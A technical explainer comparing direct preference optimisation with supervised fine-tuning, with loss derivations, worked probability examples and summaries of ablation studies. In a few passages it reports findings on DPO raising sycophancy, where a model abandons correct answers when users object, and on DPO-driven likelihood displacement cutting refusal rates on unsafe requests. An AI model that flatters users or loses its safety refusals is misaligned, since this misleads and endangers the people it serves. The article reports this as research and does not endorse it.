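# Do the gains from direct preference optimisation come from its training loss or from its training data?

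## What does it mean to credit a gain to the loss or to the data?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that takes more work. In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO does the same job with a single loss, which is the formula that training minimises. Lambert's *Lecture 6* gives the core of DPO in four lines of code.

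Models usually do better on standard tests after DPO. But a DPO run introduces new answers as well as a new loss, and either could explain the improvement. If the good answers in the dataset cause it, a developer could train on them with ordinary supervised learning instead of DPO, whereas if the loss causes it, the developer needs the bad answers too.

### How a model reaches the DPO stage

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls everything after this stage post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to raise the probability of those answers.

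Preference training comes next. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the summarisation data that Rafailov and colleagues used, the prompt is a Reddit post, the two answers are summaries of it, and a human judge picked one. Most newer datasets use labels from a strong language model instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this step as a change in the unit of supervision, from a text to imitate in SFT to a ranking in preference training.

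The starting model is the model before DPO training. DPO keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and measures every change in probability against that copy. In the original recipe, both answers in each pair are sampled from the starting model (on-policy answers), so the model could already have written every answer in the dataset. Many later datasets use answers from other models, often stronger ones, and then the model can learn something new from the chosen answers alone.

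### The two losses

Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to y after x. That probability is a product over all the answer's tokens and is tiny for any answer of normal length, so the formulas use its natural logarithm. The SFT loss for one example is

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

and training lowers its average over the dataset. The loss falls when the answer becomes more probable. Nothing else enters it.

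For DPO, write c for the chosen answer, r for the rejected one and π₀ for the reference model. Define the shift of an answer as the change in its log-probability since the run began:

Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

The DPO loss for one pair is then

DPO loss = −log σ( β × [Δ(c) − Δ(r)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β (beta) is a positive number that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put its usual values between 0.03 and 0.1. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the formula as a prediction problem, where the σ term is the predicted probability that c is the preferred answer and the loss is the standard penalty for a poor prediction.

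For one pair at β = 0.1, the model and the reference model are identical at the first step, so both shifts are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the difference between the shifts is 10. β scales this down to 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. A shift of 5 is large, since it makes the chosen answer about 148 times as probable as before. At β = 1, a difference of only 1 would produce the same loss, which is why a high β keeps the model near the reference model and a low β lets it move further away.

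The DPO loss is also 0.313 if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 15, since it depends only on the difference between the two changes. The SFT loss on the chosen answer distinguishes the two cases. It falls by 5 when the answer gains probability and rises by 5 when the answer loses it. Lambert shows a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin between the answers widened while the chosen answer's log-probability drifted down. Because the DPO loss measures only this margin, Wills and colleagues caution that a model can fit the preferences better without writing better answers.

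The gradient sets the direction of each training step and so determines how the step pushes each answer's log-probability. An SFT step pushes up the log-probability of the given answer, with equal weight on every example. A DPO step pushes up the chosen answer and pushes down the rejected one, and it multiplies both pushes by β and by a weight, σ(β × [Δ(r) − Δ(c)]). In the worked pair, the weight starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.27 when the loss reaches 0.313. If the shifts had been the same size but in the wrong direction, the weight would have risen to 0.73, so pairs that the model orders wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

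In practice, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one interfere with each other, because both probabilities depend on the same network. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes how lowering the rejected answer's probability can also lower the chosen one's. The DPO loss has an exact minimiser, a reweighted version of the reference model, which the next section derives.

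### Why an improvement after DPO settles nothing

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how much one run can change. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version that reasons step by step improved at every stage of post-training (SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO data for the seven-billion-parameter chat version. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from the responses of a pool of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs cover multi-turn conversations.

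Between the "before" score and the "after" score, such a run makes six changes:

- It adds prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a copy of an Olmo 3 recipe, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 pairs, in which some sources of prompts appear only at the DPO stage.
- It adds chosen answers, many of them from a model that may be stronger than the one in training.
- It adds rejected answers, which SFT leaves out.
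- It adds labels, which carry a judge's opinion or a rule of thumb such as "the bigger model's answer is better".
- It adds training steps.
- It changes the loss.

Any of these six changes could raise a test score. The answers from Qwen3-32B might account for the whole gain, in which case a model trained to imitate them with SFT would have improved as much. The improvement measured after DPO is the combined effect of all six changes.

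It is also a statement about particular tests. The studies in the sections that follow rely mostly on six:

- AlpacaEval 2 covers general conversation. A judge model compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's, and the length-controlled win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model, adjusted for answer length.
- GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems in words.
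- MATH contains harder problems, in the style of school competitions.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
- IFEval measures instruction following through requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.
- TruthfulQA uses questions that invite a popular misconception, and measures whether answers are truthful and informative.

All of them have weaknesses, which a later section discusses. Many of the experiments start from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, another open model from the Allen Institute. Before any further training, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured its MMLU score as 66.1, while Pan and colleagues measured it as 62.1. Differences in test set-up can therefore be as large as many of the effects in dispute, so it is only safe to compare scores within one study. The model is also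 weak by current standards. It scores 31.2 on MATH, compared with 96.2 for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, and it's unclear how far findings from it apply to models as strong as Olmo.

### Experiments that separate the causes

The most direct test is the same-data comparison, which trains one copy of the starting model by DPO on the pairs and another by SFT on the chosen answers of those pairs. Rafailov and colleagues ran a version of this test in the original DPO paper, where they called the SFT model Preferred-FT. On summarisation, DPO and Preferred-FT started from the same SFT model, so the comparison is clean. On dialogue, no suitable SFT model existed, so DPO started from the Preferred-FT model. The DPO model had therefore trained on the chosen answers in two stages, and its lead over Preferred-FT partly reflects the extra training.

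If SFT on the chosen answers matches DPO, the new prompts and chosen answers are enough to explain the gain. If SFT falls short, the result is harder to interpret because the two runs differ in more than the loss formula. Only the DPO run uses the rejected answers and a reference model that limits how far training moves it. The two methods also need different learning rates. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained an SFT model at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and searched rates of 10⁻⁶ and below for the preference stage that followed, so an SFT run with DPO settings could do worse simply because its learning rate is too low. The starting model's earlier training matters too. Geng and colleagues note that Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on strong answers, which may leave less for another round to add.

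Reversing the labels swaps which answer in each pair is marked "chosen" and which "rejected", while keeping the prompts, the answers, the number of steps and the loss the same. Blank and colleagues did this with the Qwen3 pairs from Olmo 3 in a study of sycophancy, which they measured as the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate was about 12 per cent before DPO, 35 per cent after DPO with the original labels, and 0.6 per cent after DPO with reversed labels. Extra training on the same text cannot explain an effect that changes direction with the labels. But reversal also puts a different model's answers on the chosen side, so it leaves open whether the chosen answers or their contrast with the rejected ones made the difference.

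Pairs of equally good answers help separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. Geng and colleagues built a toy case in which "quality" meant the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data. DPO with three headings in both answers barely changed it, at 6.1. The two DPO runs share a loss and have equally good chosen answers, so the jump to 81.1 must come from the poorer rejected answers. This design is weaker in realistic settings, because two answers with the same overall score may still differ in tone or length, and a model can learn that difference.

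*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes most of these controls in one study. The researchers added a pattern representing a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They scored each model by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms. Each training run started from the SFT version of Olmo 3.1 32B and used 5,000 preference pairs.

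| Training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 |
| SFT on chosen answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on chosen answers, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model | −15.6 |
| SFT on rejected answers | −16.2 |

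The drift penalty did not fix SFT, and DPO worked nearly as well without a reference model, so SFT's problem here is not the lack of an anchor to the reference model. The shuffled run's score of +0.6 is far above −11.5 but amounts to no ability, because a model that always answered "no" would score zero. The DPO loss therefore needs informative labels to produce this behaviour. We cannot tell from either study whether this holds for ordinary answers, or how much DPO improves a model in general, because noticing an injected concept is an unusual skill and sycophancy is a narrow behaviour.

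Pan and colleagues tested which side of the pair matters by holding one side fixed and varying the other. They collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. In one set of runs, the chosen answer was always the best of the five and the rejected answer varied. In the other, the rejected answer was always the worst and the chosen answer varied. A better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so either could explain a rise in the score. To separate these explanations, they added datasets in which the chosen answers stay identical and only the gap changes. The design still relies on the reward model to judge quality, and since every one of these runs uses DPO, it can't show what SFT would have done.

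The remaining design keeps the pairs and swaps the loss. Any loss that trains on chosen and rejected answers counts as a preference loss, including DPO and variants such as IPO, SimPO and ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight preference losses on one dataset, UltraFeedback, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. Such an experiment shows whether DPO's particular formula matters, but not whether preference losses as a group beat SFT. The SFT score in the main comparison can't show this either, because that model was trained on a different dataset, UltraChat. The two questions can have opposite answers. When Blank and colleagues swapped losses on the Olmo 3 pairs, six other preference losses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Lambert writes that "the algorithm matters far less than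 the base model and the data", but this remark is about variants of DPO, so it could be true even if SFT would have done worse.

### Two meanings of "data"

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers mostly determines the result of DPO. Geng and colleagues conclude that a difference in quality between the two answers in a pair can improve a model even when the chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes. Both are claims about data, and both groups ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. But "data" can mean the chosen answers alone or the contrast between the two answers in a pair, and much of the disagreement in this literature depends on which meaning is used.

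How to read a same-data comparison depends on what "data" means. Suppose DPO improves a model and SFT on the chosen answers does not. A reader who counts only the chosen answers as data will say that both runs had the same data, and will credit the loss. Another reader, who takes "data" to mean the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, will object that the SFT run had only half of the data, and will credit the data. They agree on the results, so repeating the comparison with more prompts or seeds would not settle their disagreement.

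A full factorial experiment, which would normally resolve this sort of dispute by testing each loss on each kind of data, is impossible here because the DPO formula has no value without a rejected answer and the SFT formula has no term for one. In the experiment with bold headings, the contrast in the pairs and the loss that uses it raised the count only together, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the 81.1 headings belongs to each. When SFT on the chosen answers does as well as DPO, the gain can be credited to the data, because the chosen answers are sufficient by themselves.

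## How does the DPO loss differ mathematically from supervised training?

If a model could fit any distribution of answers exactly, SFT on the chosen answers would make it reproduce them in the proportions found in the data, whatever it wrote before. DPO would instead reweight the reference model's answers, favouring those that appear most often among the chosen answers relative to how often they appear among the rejected ones. A DPO model can therefore end up better or worse than the chosen answers it trained on, though under some conditions the two losses lead to nearly the same model.

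### The distribution that minimises each loss

For a given prompt, π_w(y) is the share of chosen answers that are y, and π_l(y) is the share of rejected answers that are y (w for winning, l for losing). The SFT loss is the average of −log π(y) over the chosen answers, where π(y) is the model's probability of y. This loss is lowest when π equals π_w, and that minimiser does not depend on the reference model.

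For DPO, Pan and colleagues proved that the minimiser is

π_DPO(y) ∝ π₀(y) × [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Their proof takes a functional derivative of the loss, but comparing the answers two at a time leads to the same place:

1. Take any two answers, a and b. If the chosen and rejected answers come from independent draws, the pair with a chosen and b rejected occurs with frequency π_w(a) × π_l(b). The pair with b chosen and a rejected occurs with frequency π_w(b) × π_l(a).
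2. Let z = β × [Δ(a) − Δ(b)], where Δ is the shift in log-probability since the run began. The loss is −log σ(z) when a is the chosen answer and −log σ(−z) when b is. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), this is the ordinary problem of predicting a two-way outcome, and the best σ(z) is the actual share of these pairs in which a is the chosen answer.
3. σ(z) equals that share when z is the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, which gives β × [Δ(a) − Δ(b)] = log[π_w(a)/π_l(a)] − log[π_w(b)/π_l(b)].
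4. Every pair of answers meets this condition at once if β × Δ(y) = log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)] plus a constant. Dividing by β and undoing the logarithm gives the formula.

Rafailov and colleagues had derived a similar formula from RLHF. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The optimal model gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(reward(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β × Δ(y) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so DPO can do without a reward model. This derivation assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a to b is σ(reward(a) − reward(b)).

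The result of Pan and colleagues needs no such assumption about the judge. In their version log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)] takes the place of the reward, so the dataset alone fixes how much an answer is worth. They also show that the same distribution minimises

KL(π ‖ π_w) − KL(π ‖ π_l) + β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The three terms pull the model towards the distribution of chosen answers (π_w), away from the rejected answers, and back towards the reference model. SFT on the chosen answers only pulls the model towards π_w.

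### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, one bad, one middling and one good. The starting model already does fairly well. The chosen answers in the dataset are worse than the model's own, and the rejected answers are worse still.

| | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, π₀ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chosen answers, π_w | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
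| Rejected answers, π_l | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Ratio π_w/π_l | 0.50 | 1.43 | 4.00 |
| **After SFT on the chosen answers** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **After DPO, β = 1** | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| **After DPO, β = 0.1** | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

At β = 1, DPO multiplies each answer's starting probability by the ratio of its frequency among chosen answers to its frequency among rejected ones. This gives 0.10, 0.71 and 1.20, which rescale to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The good answer's probability doubles from 0.30 to 0.60. SFT lowers it to 0.20, because SFT copies the chosen answers and only a fifth of them are good. DPO does better with the same chosen answers because the good answer is four times as common among them as among the rejected ones.

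If the rejected answers come from the starting model, then π_l = π₀. At β = 1, π_l and π₀ cancel in the formula, leaving only π_w. DPO then reaches 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, the same result as SFT, which is worse than the starting model.

With β = 0.1, the formula raises every ratio to the tenth power. In the original example this is harmless, since the good answer has the highest ratio and takes nearly all the probability. But when π_l = π₀, the bad answer has the highest ratio (0.30/0.20 = 1.5), and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. DPO then gives the bad answer a probability of 0.96 and the good one 0.0004. At the values of β developers usually choose, DPO exaggerates whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not it is an improvement. Real runs are short and stop well before the minimum, so these figures show which way the probabilities move more than where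 they end up.

The formula implies that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve when β = 1 and π_l = π₀, but it does not imply a general limit. Pan and colleagues infer a general limit from the formula and point to that case, but in the first example the same formula takes the model well past the chosen answers.

They also argue that the rejected answers may matter little. If two sets of rejected answers differ only where chosen answers are rare, the ratios can be similar and so can the resulting models. But this depends on where the sets differ. If the rejected answers in the example are changed to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and everything else stays the same, the good answer's final probability at β = 1 is 0.26 instead of 0.60. So the theorem is compatible with either view of which answers matter most.

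### What the formula assumes

Independent draws are realistic for some datasets. In the Olmo 3 pairs that match an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B, each model writes its answer without seeing the other's, and the label depends on which model wrote it. The assumption fails when a judge picks between two answers, because whether an answer is "chosen" then depends on the other answer.

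A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model writes a and b equally often, we sample two answers at a time, and a judge prefers a in 90 per cent of the mixed pairs. The true DPO minimiser at β = 1 makes a nine times as probable as b. If pairs of identical answers stay in the dataset, π_w is 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b, π_l is the reverse, and the formula makes a only 5.4 times as probable as b.

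The formula also needs overlapping support, meaning that any answer that can occur as chosen can also occur as rejected, and vice versa. Otherwise some ratio is zero or infinite. Real datasets almost never meet this condition, because a long answer typically appears only once, as either chosen or rejected. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, in that case, the loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probability goes to zero and every chosen answer keeps some probability, however little. The remaining probability can go to any answers that are never rejected in the data. This holds for any positive β, because an infinite margin multiplied by β is still infinite.

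More data would not remove this freedom. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that even with unlimited pairs the minimiser is arbitrary outside the answers that the data cover. Scaling down the probabilities of all the covered answers by the same factor, and distributing the freed probability among other answers in any way, leaves the ratios between the covered answers unchanged, and therefore the loss too. If the example had a fourth answer that never occurred in the pairs, the DPO loss would be equally low whether that answer had a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. SFT does not allow this freedom, because its loss rises whenever probability moves away from the chosen answers.

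### When the model in training writes the rejected answers

Pan and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient has nearly the same direction as the gradient of SFT with a KL penalty when the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model writes new rejected answers at every step.

Both pushes in a DPO step are weighted by σ(z), where z = β × [Δ(r) − Δ(c)]. When z is near zero, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. If we keep only the constant ½, the pushes on the rejected answers average to zero, because the model generates those answers in proportion to their probability, and lowering them all in that proportion would make the probabilities sum to less than one. The remaining pushes, on the chosen answers, equal the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2.

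The z/4 term adds a pull back towards the reference model, and a small correction that reduces the weight on chosen answers which have already gained probability. Ignoring that correction, the result is

DPO gradient ≈ (β/2) × gradient of [ SFT loss + (β/2) × KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

The approximation is accurate only when β times the difference between the two shifts is small, because that product is the input to the logistic function. At β = 0.1 and a difference of 10, the true weight is 0.27 and the linear approximation gives 0.25. At a difference of 30, the true weight is 0.05 and the approximation gives −0.25, which has the wrong sign. Long answers can reach large differences more easily because log-probabilities add up over all the tokens of an answer.

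The three-answer example agrees with the theorem. Replacing π_l with the current model in the minimiser formula and solving gives a resting point proportional to π_w^(1/(1+β)) × π₀^(β/(1+β)). At β = 0.1, the good answer's probability settles at 0.21, almost the SFT value of 0.20. It would have fallen to 0.0004 with rejected answers sampled once from the starting model. Fresh sampling prevents this because a bad answer that becomes more common in the model's output also appears more often as a rejected answer, which stops its rise. If rejected answers are sampled only once, before training, the near-equivalence holds only early in the run, while the model still resembles π₀. When Pan and colleagues tested the theorem on a language model with fresh sampling, DPO and SFT had similar scores, as the next section describes.

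### Can an answer gain probability if the data never contain it?

Pan and colleagues also state that a DPO step leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer never occurs in the pairs, and they conclude that DPO can make good answers more likely only if the dataset contains them. Kim and colleagues prove the same theorem. Both proofs treat the model as a table with a separate adjustable entry for each answer, so a DPO step doesn't adjust the entry for an answer that appears in no pair.

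Even for a table, this is only approximately true, because the probabilities must add up to one. If a step lowers the probability of a common rejected answer by more than it raises that of a rare chosen one, the probabilities of all the absent answers rise a little.

The larger problem is that a neural network, unlike a table, uses the same parameters for all answers to all prompts, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. DPO affects results on tests that use new prompts. Read literally, the theorem would rule this out, because the training data contain no answers to those prompts. The model that learned to write 81 bold headings from answers with two or three is also producing text unlike any in its data.

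Kim and colleagues observed this in an experiment where they took one gradient step on a single pair and measured the probabilities of several answers before and after. As the theorem predicts, the chosen answer gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and unrelated answers barely changed. But an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one, and absent from the data, also gained noticeably. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers lost probability, which they attributed to interference between pairs with related meanings. The theorem seems to describe unrelated answers fairly well but related answers poorly, and the related ones matter more because most good answers to a prompt resemble one another.

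For answers that do occur in the data, the same analysis shows that DPO pushes an answer's probability up if it wins more of its comparisons than the current model implies, and down if it wins fewer. SFT has no equivalent rule, since a step on a chosen answer always pushes its probability up. At the start of a DPO run, the implied win rate is 50 per cent for every answer. An answer that wins 70 per cent of its comparisons gains probability until its implied rate reaches 70 per cent, and if training overshoots, later steps push it back down. Generalisation between answers complicates this rule too, but the rule shows why DPO can stop or reverse where SFT would keep raising an answer's probability.

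### How two weak teachers can point towards the truth

Shared parameters can help. Geng and colleagues prove that the difference between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in two-class logistic regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of d random numbers. A model is an arrow in d-dimensional space, and it assigns an input to one class if the input points within 90 degrees of the arrow, and to the other class otherwise. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true one. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80 per cent accuracy, 54 degrees gives 70 per cent and 72 degrees gives 60 per cent.

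In one example, a student model is 80 per cent accurate and its two teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate. Both teachers label every input. The 70 per cent teacher's label is treated as chosen and the 60 per cent teacher's as rejected, even when the weaker teacher is right. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected label with equal weight, which amounts to DPO without the logistic function or the reference model. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from inputs where they disagree.

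On average, each step moves the student in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's arrow, with both scaled to length one. The component of this difference along the true arrow is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279. This component is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the other, even if both are poor. SFT on the stronger teacher's labels would instead move the student towards that teacher's arrow and, if run to convergence, reduce the student's accuracy to 70 per cent.

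The difference also contains the teachers' errors, the parts of their arrows at right angles to the truth. Training helps at first only if

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines for the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own error. Here the left-hand side is 0.279 × 0.345 = 0.096. Errors that both teachers share cancel in the subtraction. The harmful case is a stronger teacher that makes the student's mistakes and a weaker teacher that does not, because training then reinforces those mistakes.

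When d is large, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the overlap is small for randomly drawn teachers. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs improve the student in this example.

But the improvement can be very small. If the errors of the student and both teachers are exactly perpendicular to one another, the student can reach an accuracy of at most about 80.2 per cent. Training for too long then lowers its accuracy, because the student's arrow turns towards the difference between the teachers, which has an accuracy of only 57 per cent. The theorem therefore explains why weak pairs can move the student in the right direction, but not the size of the gains that Geng and colleagues measured on language models, which a later section covers. It also assumes random errors, which is generous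 for language models because they learn from much the same text and probably share many mistakes.

### Likelihood displacement

Shared parameters can also make the chosen answer less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so log-probability shifts of −2 for the chosen answer and −12 for the rejected one give the same loss as the worked pair, 0.313, even though the chosen answer has dropped to about a seventh of its starting probability.

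During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiments use one prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and single-token answers. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they trained OLMo-1B by DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. In both cases, tokens from outside the preference pair gained probability, which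 is further evidence against reading the absent-answer theorem literally.

A model scores each token by taking the product of the token's fixed vector and the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so a token's score rises to the extent that its own vector aligns with this difference. For example, suppose the vectors lie on a single scale of negativity, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is −1, and the step moves the state towards "Yes". "Never" loses twice as much score as "No", which lowers the loss as intended, but "Yes" gains score, whereas an SFT step on "No" would have raised "No".

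For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) from the model's internal states. They sum the states over the tokens of each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. To test the score, they ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by it and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Chosen answers gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more probability as the group's score rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

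Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. But the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals by more than the SFT term did. So the DPO loss makes displacement possible, but whether it happens depends largely on how similar the two answers in each pair are.

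*Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the same weakness in terms of the loss, showing that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the chosen answer. If chosen and rejected answers both lose probability on average, answers outside the data must gain it. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answers gained probability, but so did another output that already had a high probability after SFT. Displacement need not be harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models on standard tests, so it probably often shifts probability to answers that are just as good.

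### Neither loss is a measure of win rate

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) judges training methods by whether they improve a model's win rate against another model, and on this basis groups DPO with SFT on preferred answers. With either method, the loss can fall while the win rate gets worse.

In the counterexample for DPO, the loss falls even though the model gets far worse. There are three answers, of which a is better than b and both are far better than c. The original model, which generates the pairs, writes a and b 49.95 per cent of the time each and c 0.1 per cent of the time. The judge prefers a to b in nine cases out of ten and never prefers c. A second model writes c 90 per cent of the time, a 9 per cent and b 1 per cent. At β = 1, its average DPO loss, excluding pairs of identical answers, is 0.36, compared with 0.69 for the original. Its loss is lower because it orders a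 and b correctly, and pairs that contain c are too rare to add much to the average. The SFT loss would have risen, because a and b both lost probability. But in the earlier three-answer example, the SFT loss falls even though the probability of the good answer drops from 0.30 to 0.20.

SFT and DPO produce different models when their losses are fully minimised. The DPO counterexample concerns a model partway through training, and the true minimiser would have made c rarer. SFT can miss the best win rate even when it fits its data perfectly. Suppose that the starting model writes two answers to each prompt, a consistent judge picks the better one, and SFT trains on the winners. A perfect fit gives a model that answers like the better of two draws. It beats a fresh draw from the starting model two times in three, because each of the three draws is equally likely to be the best. One round of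 SFT on these pairs cannot exceed that win rate. DPO on the same pairs can, because its minimiser concentrates on the best answers as β gets smaller.

In practice, how easy a loss is to optimise can matter more than where its minimum lies. *Preference learning made easy* finds that methods which directly optimise win rate have better theoretical properties than those that don't, but can perform worse because they are hard to optimise.

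## When does supervised training match DPO?

SFT comes closest to DPO when the chosen answers are much better than what the model already writes and the test is general conversation. It more often falls short of DPO on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. The best evidence comes from a 2024 study and a 2025 study, and neither shows that DPO in its usual form is equivalent to SFT.

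### Answers or labels from GPT-4

By early 2024, developers had built many open chat models by fine-tuning a base model on answers from GPT-3.5, then running preference training with labels from the stronger GPT-4, a method known as AI feedback. The preference training usually helped a lot. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* whether developers could have skipped it by fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers instead of GPT-3.5's.

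They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In their terms, a "teacher" is a strong model that writes answers for SFT, and a "critic" is a strong model that picks the better answer in a pair. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude served as teachers, and GPT-4 and Claude as critics. The DPO recipe had three steps:

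1. Train the base model by SFT on the teacher's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts.
2. For each of the other prompts, take one answer from the teacher and one from the new SFT model, and ask the critic which is better.
3. Run DPO on these pairs.

The alternative was SFT alone, on the teacher's answers to all the prompts. The DPO recipe lost little by using only 10 per cent of the prompts for its first step, because SFT on the remaining 90 per cent had barely improved Llama 7B. The researchers also gave DPO favourable conditions by pairing a teacher's answer with the model's own, which they found worked better than the usual practice of sampling both from the model.

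They scored the models on the original AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to that of an older GPT-3 model across 805 instructions. This score does not adjust for answer length, unlike the AlpacaEval 2 score used elsewhere in this literature.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers, DPO clearly beat SFT, in some cases by more than 10 points. Only Llama 7B with GPT-4 as critic improved just modestly. But when GPT-4 or Claude wrote the SFT answers, SFT alone matched or beat the DPO recipe for every base model.

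Sharma and colleagues concluded that DPO had looked good because the critic was stronger than the teacher. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers left the model with a lot to learn, and it learned some of that from GPT-4's labels. If this is right, DPO's advantage should disappear when the same model is both teacher and critic. In their test with GPT-4 in both roles, DPO added little or nothing to SFT on GPT-4's answers. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B did worse after the DPO recipe than after SFT alone.

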